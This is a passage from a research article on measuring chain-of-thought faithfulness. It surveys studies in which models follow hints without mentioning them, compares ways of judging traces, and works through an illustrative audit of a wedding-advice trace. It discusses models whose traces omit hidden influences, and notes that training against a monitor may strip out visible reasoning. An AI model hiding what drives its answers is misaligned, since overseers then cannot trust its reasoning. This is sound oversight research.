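The second line keeps the hint out of the prompt, much like the transplant experiment by Macar and colleagues. When the hint was a professor's opinion, its indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. The balance between direct and indirect effects depended on the hint. An answer given in the prompt's metadata mostly had a direct effect, while black squares marking the suggested option mostly acted through the trace.

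This is good evidence that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, although the model may sometimes just be copying a stated answer. In Qwen3-32B, traces written under metadata hints even made the hinted answer less likely when the researchers removed the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that traces leave out hints partly because space is limited. To test this, they sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. If c of n samples mention it, this is

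faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 for k = 16. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would also reach about 0.89, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. The measure shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, but not that a particular trace would have done so with more room. The researchers didn't give individual traces more space.

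The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend causal tests such as activation patching, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. They mainly disagree about whether a trace must mention an influence to count as faithful.

The results also depend on the type of hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with complex hints, such as an arithmetic expression that the model had to solve to find the suggested answer. Models followed these hints without mentioning them at a rate of at most 0.30, even when they could have decoded the hint without writing anything. The paper suggests that training may have made models tend to write out this work. If so, later training against a monitor could remove that tendency.

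### What counts as mentioning a hint

Even a simple count of how many traces acknowledge a hint depends on who or what does the counting. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 traces from 12 open-weight models that had switched to a hinted answer, and classified every trace in three ways:

| Classifier | Traces counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Search for 38 text patterns | 74.4% |
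| The same search, then a panel of three language models for the remaining traces | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% |

The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the search and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%, both far above the 39% that Barez and colleagues cite, although that figure comes from a different setup.

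The measures disagreed most on hints in which someone suggests an answer. The search and panel counted 97.3% of these traces as faithful, while Claude counted only 53.9%. In Young's example, a trace mentions a professor's suggestion of B, then analyses the question and also arrives at B. The text search counted this as an acknowledgement. Claude did not, because it found no statement that the hint was a reason for the answer.

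Claude's stricter reading seems more useful. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is at least suspicious. But models sometimes change their answers by chance, so some of these claims may be true. Asking each question several times with and without the hint would help show how often answers change by chance.

### Causal use and honest reporting

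Much of this conflict comes from using "faithful" for two properties. A step has *causal use* if later computation depends on its content. A trace is an *honest report* if it accurately describes what led to the answer, including influences from outside the trace.

Suppose a user asks whether Tom would take offence and adds that they would be furious in his place. The remark sways the model, which writes that guests expect the host to wait and answers that Tom would take offence. When a researcher changes the model's sentence to say that guests expect the host to start without them, the model answers that Tom wouldn't. The sentence is an intermediate variable, but the original trace is a poor report of what led to the answer because it leaves out the user's remark.

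A sentence in the trace can also be an accurate report without affecting the answer. For example, the trace might say, "The user would be furious, so Tom probably would be too." This could be accurate even if the model takes its answer directly from the user's remark, in which case deleting the sentence wouldn't change the answer.

| Test | What it mainly measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
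| Edit a step and predict the new answer | Causal use of the edited content | Influences that the trace leaves out |
| Delete or resample a step | Whether the answer needs the step | Use of a step that the model can replace |
| Replace the trace with dots | Whether the answer needs the trace as a whole | Which steps matter |
| Unlearn the content of a step | Use of the underlying knowledge in a direct answer | Use of the written sentence |
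| Separate a hint's direct and indirect effects | How much of the hint's influence passes through the trace | Whether the trace reports the hint |
| Look for a mention of the hint | Honest reporting of one known influence | Other influences, and whether the mention affects the answer |
| Ask a person or model to judge the trace | Whether the text reads like an honest report | Causes that leave no sign in the text |

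Even tests in the same family do not always agree. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score well on one test and then applied the others in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Among four tests that cut, corrupt, paraphrase or replace the trace, training for one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. We might expect about 36 on each dataset if the tests were unrelated. The tests seem to be related, but a better score on one is weak evidence of a better score on another.

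One experiment can measure both properties. Jia and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, and tried several methods to make its traces more faithful. Afterwards, the traces mentioned the hints more often. To test whether these mentions had any effect, the researchers changed the hint separately in the prompt and in the trace. They concluded that the training had made the answer depend more on what the trace said, and had not just added a sentence about the hint.

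## A worked audit of one commonsense trace

Suppose someone asks an open-weight model whether it's a good idea to hold an outdoor wedding in Chennai, a city on India's southeast coast, in November. The model writes six steps and answers "only with cover":

> 1. A wedding is a lovely thing to plan.
> 2. November falls in the northeast monsoon.
> 3. As for the venue, a covered one would be best.
> 4. Chennai usually gets a lot of rain at that time of year.
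> 5. So the wedding should be outdoors only if there is cover on hand.
> 6. My advice is to go ahead only with a marquee or a hall nearby.

The trace and all of the model's results in this example are illustrative. The climate figures and the published findings are real.

To find out which of these sentences the model uses, a researcher could work in this order:

1. Ask for an answer without a trace.
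2. Sort the answers into three classes, using rules written in advance.
3. List the candidate propositions, each with an alternative value and a predicted target.
4. Resample from each step to screen for large effects.
5. Replace all mentions of an idea together, using sentences the model could have written.
6. Patch the hidden states.

### Checking the climate

How a model reacts to an edit depends partly on whether the edit makes the trace false, so the researcher should first check that step 2 is true. The India Meteorological Department's *Extreme Weather Events in the Month of March* has a table of monthly averages for 1991 to 2020. November is Chennai's wettest month, with an average of 373.6 mm of rain and 11.3 rainy days, while March averages 2.2 mm of rain.

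*Report on Northeast Monsoon* (Durai, Kumari and colleagues, 2026) gives October to December as the season and 20 October as the normal start on this coast. It also reports a large rainfall deficit in Chennai in November 2025, so step 2 describes a typical year and is not a forecast. Even in a typical November, most days are not rainy days. A model could therefore reasonably answer either "no" or "only with cover", so the answers should vary enough for resampling.

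### Classes and predictions

The three classes are "yes", "only with cover" and "no". An answer belongs in the second class only if it makes shelter a condition. Advice to check the forecast doesn't count. A judge model can sort the answers.

| Proposition | Steps | Alternative | Predicted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| November is wet | 2 and 4 | November is dry | More "yes" |
| A covered venue is best | 3 | An open lawn is best | Less "only with cover" |
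| A wedding is lovely to plan | 1 | A wedding takes a lot of planning | No change |

The pleasantry in step 1 is a control.

The table leaves out steps 5 and 6 because they state the answer, so editing them would mostly test whether the model copies it. Garcia tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on 150 commonsense questions. Corrupting the last step, which contained the answer, lowered accuracy from 82% to 29%. Corrupting the reasoning step just before it had no measurable effect.

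### Screening the steps

The researcher collects 100 answers without a trace and 100 rollouts from each of six points in the trace. These are the illustrative results:

| Starting point | Yes | Only with cover | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace, forced answer | 6% | 41% | 53% |
| Before step 1 | 8% | 43% | 49% |
| After step 1 (pleasantry) | 10% | 42% | 48% |
| After step 2 (monsoon) | 7% | 44% | 49% |
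| After step 3 (venue) | 5% | 69% | 26% |
| After step 4 (rain again) | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| After step 5 (conclusion) | 0% | 99% | 1% |

The model gives much the same mix of answers with and without reasoning, so its stored information about Chennai is probably enough to answer directly. After step 5, the answer is the same in 99% of rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues stopped analysing a trace once this share passed 98%. By that rule, the answer is settled by the end of step 5, and step 6 only repeats it.

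Neither sentence about the rain seems to matter, but suppose that 94 of the 100 rollouts from just before step 2 mention the rain anyway. The screen has then mostly compared traces that mention the rain with other traces that mention it, and the six rollouts that don't are too few for a separate estimate.

The venue sentence has the clearest effect among the steps that don't state the answer. It raises "only with cover" by 25 percentage points. This could be because the model uses the word "covered", or because any sentence about the venue triggers an association with marquees.

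Screening with the True-Thinking Score would take less compute. However, Zhao and colleagues describe the score as approximate and focused on maths, and this trace has no numbers to alter.

### How many rollouts to run

If the true share of an answer is p, the standard error of an estimate from n rollouts is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For 100 rollouts and a share near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such groups, or arms, has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance. An experiment of this size would detect a true 10-point effect only about 30% of the time.

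The number of rollouts needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. These are the defaults for the *power twoproportions* command in the statistics program Stata. For shares of 45% and 55%, the formula gives about 390 per arm. The *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary research institute, recommends 90% power for confirmatory studies, which would take about 520 per arm.

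A difference of a given size takes the most rollouts to detect when the shares are near 50%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes only about 140 rollouts per arm, but the researcher doesn't know the shares in advance.

The audit makes six planned comparisons, four about Chennai and two about an invented town. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. To reduce this risk, the Holm correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

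To keep 80% power at the strictest threshold, the researcher replaces 1.96 with 2.64 in the formula, which gives about 600 rollouts per arm. The correction can change a study's conclusions. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing model evaluations, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

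The tests should use new rollouts, because a step may have stood out in the screen partly by luck. If so, its effect will tend to look smaller in the new rollouts.

### Told that November is dry

The simplest edit is to change step 2 to "November falls in the dry season", delete everything after it and let the model continue. Suppose "yes" rises only from 7% to 9%, well within chance, and in three quarters of the rollouts the model writes something like "Actually, Chennai gets the northeast monsoon in November."

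The model read the edited sentence and corrected it, as in Kang and colleagues' addition experiments, so the nearly unchanged answers don't show that it ignored the sentence.

This kind of recovery is common, as von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They altered the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models in seven ways, including by inserting a made-up mathematical fact. The models still usually reached the right answer, though less reliably after early changes. All nine had already solved every problem in the set, so they were well placed to detect a false statement, much like a model that can correctly describe Chennai's climate.

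Moving the false climate into the question may not help. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models premises that contradicted common knowledge. For example, they told models to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did little better than guessing on such questions. Both models are now old, and a careful person might also hesitate over the cactus question, but we can't rely on a model to reason from a premise like "assume November is dry in Chennai".

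### Replacing both mentions

The model would almost never write that November is dry in Chennai, so there is no on-policy sentence with that meaning. But it could plausibly write about something other than rain, so the researcher generates a few hundred possible sentences at steps 2 and 4 and keeps those that don't mention the rain or the season.

One of them might be "November is one of the cooler months in Chennai." This is true, since the average daily maximum is 30.3°C in November and 37.3°C in May. But it is also a reason to hold the wedding outdoors, so swapping it in would change two things at once. To avoid this, both arms contain the same two sentences about the temperature, and only one arm adds the two sentences about the rain. The model continues from step 5.

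Suppose the probability of "yes" is 5% with the rain sentences and 16% without them. This difference is still clearly significant after the Holm correction, which suggests that the two sentences matter together even though neither seemed to matter in the screen.

Suppose also that the idea of rain comes back in 330 of the 600 rollouts without those sentences, and that the answer is "yes" in about 3% of the rollouts where it comes back and 32% of those where it doesn't. Unlike the 11-point difference, the 32% has the same selection problem as the blackmail study by Macar and colleagues, so it probably exaggerates the effect of removing the idea completely.

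This test shows that the rain sentences contribute to the answer. It doesn't show that the model would change its answer to match if those sentences said "dry" instead, because "dry" never appears in the test.

### The venue and the pleasantry

For step 3, the researcher changes "a covered one" to "an open lawn" and lets the model continue. Suppose "only with cover" falls from 67% to 61%. The p-value is about 0.03, which would be significant if this were the only test. But it is the fourth smallest of six p-values, so its threshold under the Holm correction is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the change is not significant.

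The venue sentence matters mainly because it brings up the venue, though the word "covered" may still have a small effect. In the screen, including a venue sentence seemed to add about 25 points, and most of that gain remains when the sentence recommends a lawn. The model probably goes on to suggest a marquee on the lawn.

In these illustrative results, changing the pleasantry moves "only with cover" from 43% to 45%, with a 95% interval of −4 to 8 points for the change. This is consistent with either no effect or a small one.

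### The same question about an invented town

To test "wet" as a value, the researcher needs a place whose climate isn't in the model's training data. The researcher changes the question to one about an outdoor wedding in Velmora, an invented town, and adds that Velmora's wet season runs from October to December. Step 2 becomes "November falls in the wet season." Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used invented names for the same reason.

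The model can now correct an edited trace only by going back to the prompt, which the researcher controls. Changing the prompt and the trace separately gives four arms. The table shows the illustrative share of "yes":

| | Trace says wet | Trace says dry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says wet | 6% | 58% |
| Prompt says dry | 31% | 88% |

Changing the trace raises "yes" by 52 points when the prompt says wet and by 57 when the prompt says dry. Changing the prompt while keeping the trace fixed raises it by 25 to 30 points. The model therefore uses the written value, but the prompt also influences the answer independently of that value.

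Patching is also easier here. "Wet" and "dry" are probably one token each, and the model writes "dry" on its own when the prompt says dry. The researcher copies the hidden states at "dry" into the other run at "wet" and lets the model continue. Suppose this raises "yes" from 6% to 41%, while patching a random position gives 7% and pasting in a random vector of the same length gives 9%. That would be good evidence that the model gets the season from this word.

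The researcher should choose the layer on other invented towns, because picking the best layer on Velmora would exaggerate the effect. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used this kind of safeguard, choosing layers on 128 questions and testing them on 512 others. It also applied the Holm correction across 72 tests and looked for an effect in both directions. Here, testing both directions would mean patching "wet" into the dry run as well, which would require another 600 rollouts.

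### What the invented town changes

The Chennai question tests whether the model can recall a fact and apply it. The Velmora question supplies the fact, so answering it is partly a reading task. The result shows that the model can use a sentence about the season as a variable, but not that it did so for Chennai, where it could get the same information from memory.

Unfamiliar names can also affect the reasoning itself. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) rewrote Wikipedia passages with invented people, places and numbers but kept the structure of the questions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models were 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate with the invented versions. When they got an invented version wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so familiarity apparently helps in some way other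 than letting the model recall the answer.

Mixing real and invented details may be worse than inventing everything. Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half of the details, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. Velmora should therefore not be a suburb of Chennai, and its prompt should not mention the northeast monsoon.

### The total cost

| Part of the audit | Rollouts |
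|---|---|
| Chennai, baseline and screen (7 × 100) | 700 |
| Velmora, without a trace and with free reasoning (2 × 100) | 200 |
| Chennai, four comparisons (8 × 600) | 4,800 |
| Velmora, four combinations and one patch (5 × 600) | 3,000 |
| Patching controls: random position, random vector, source fact (3 × 100) | 300 |
| Total | 9,000 |

At 200 tokens each, this comes to 1.8 million tokens, not counting the search for a layer or the judge's work.

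These results describe one trace for Chennai and one for Velmora. To generalize to other wedding questions, the researcher would have to repeat the audit with many places and months, and 600 rollouts of one question would not count as 600 independent pieces of evidence. Standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times as large as simple ones, according to *evalci*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a power analysis to check whether a set of questions is large enough to test the hypothesis. For a fixed budget, it is usually better to use more questions with fewer rollouts each.

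### Reading the results

Step 5 is not in the table below because the audit didn't test its content. The model reaches its answer in that step and probably copies the answer into later text.

| Pattern of results | Reading | Illustrative case |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the value moves the answer to the predicted target, and patching does the same while its controls don't | Used as a value | The wet season in Velmora |
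| Resampling one mention changes little because the model restores the idea, but replacing all mentions together changes the answer | Used but replaceable | The monsoon in Chennai |
| Having the step changes the answer, but changing the value in it has little effect | Steers later writing | The covered venue |
| Nearly all rollouts already give the same answer before the step | Restates a settled answer | The advice in step 6 |
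| The tests conflict, or they find no effect but can't rule out one large enough to matter | Undetermined | The pleasantry, after the screen alone |
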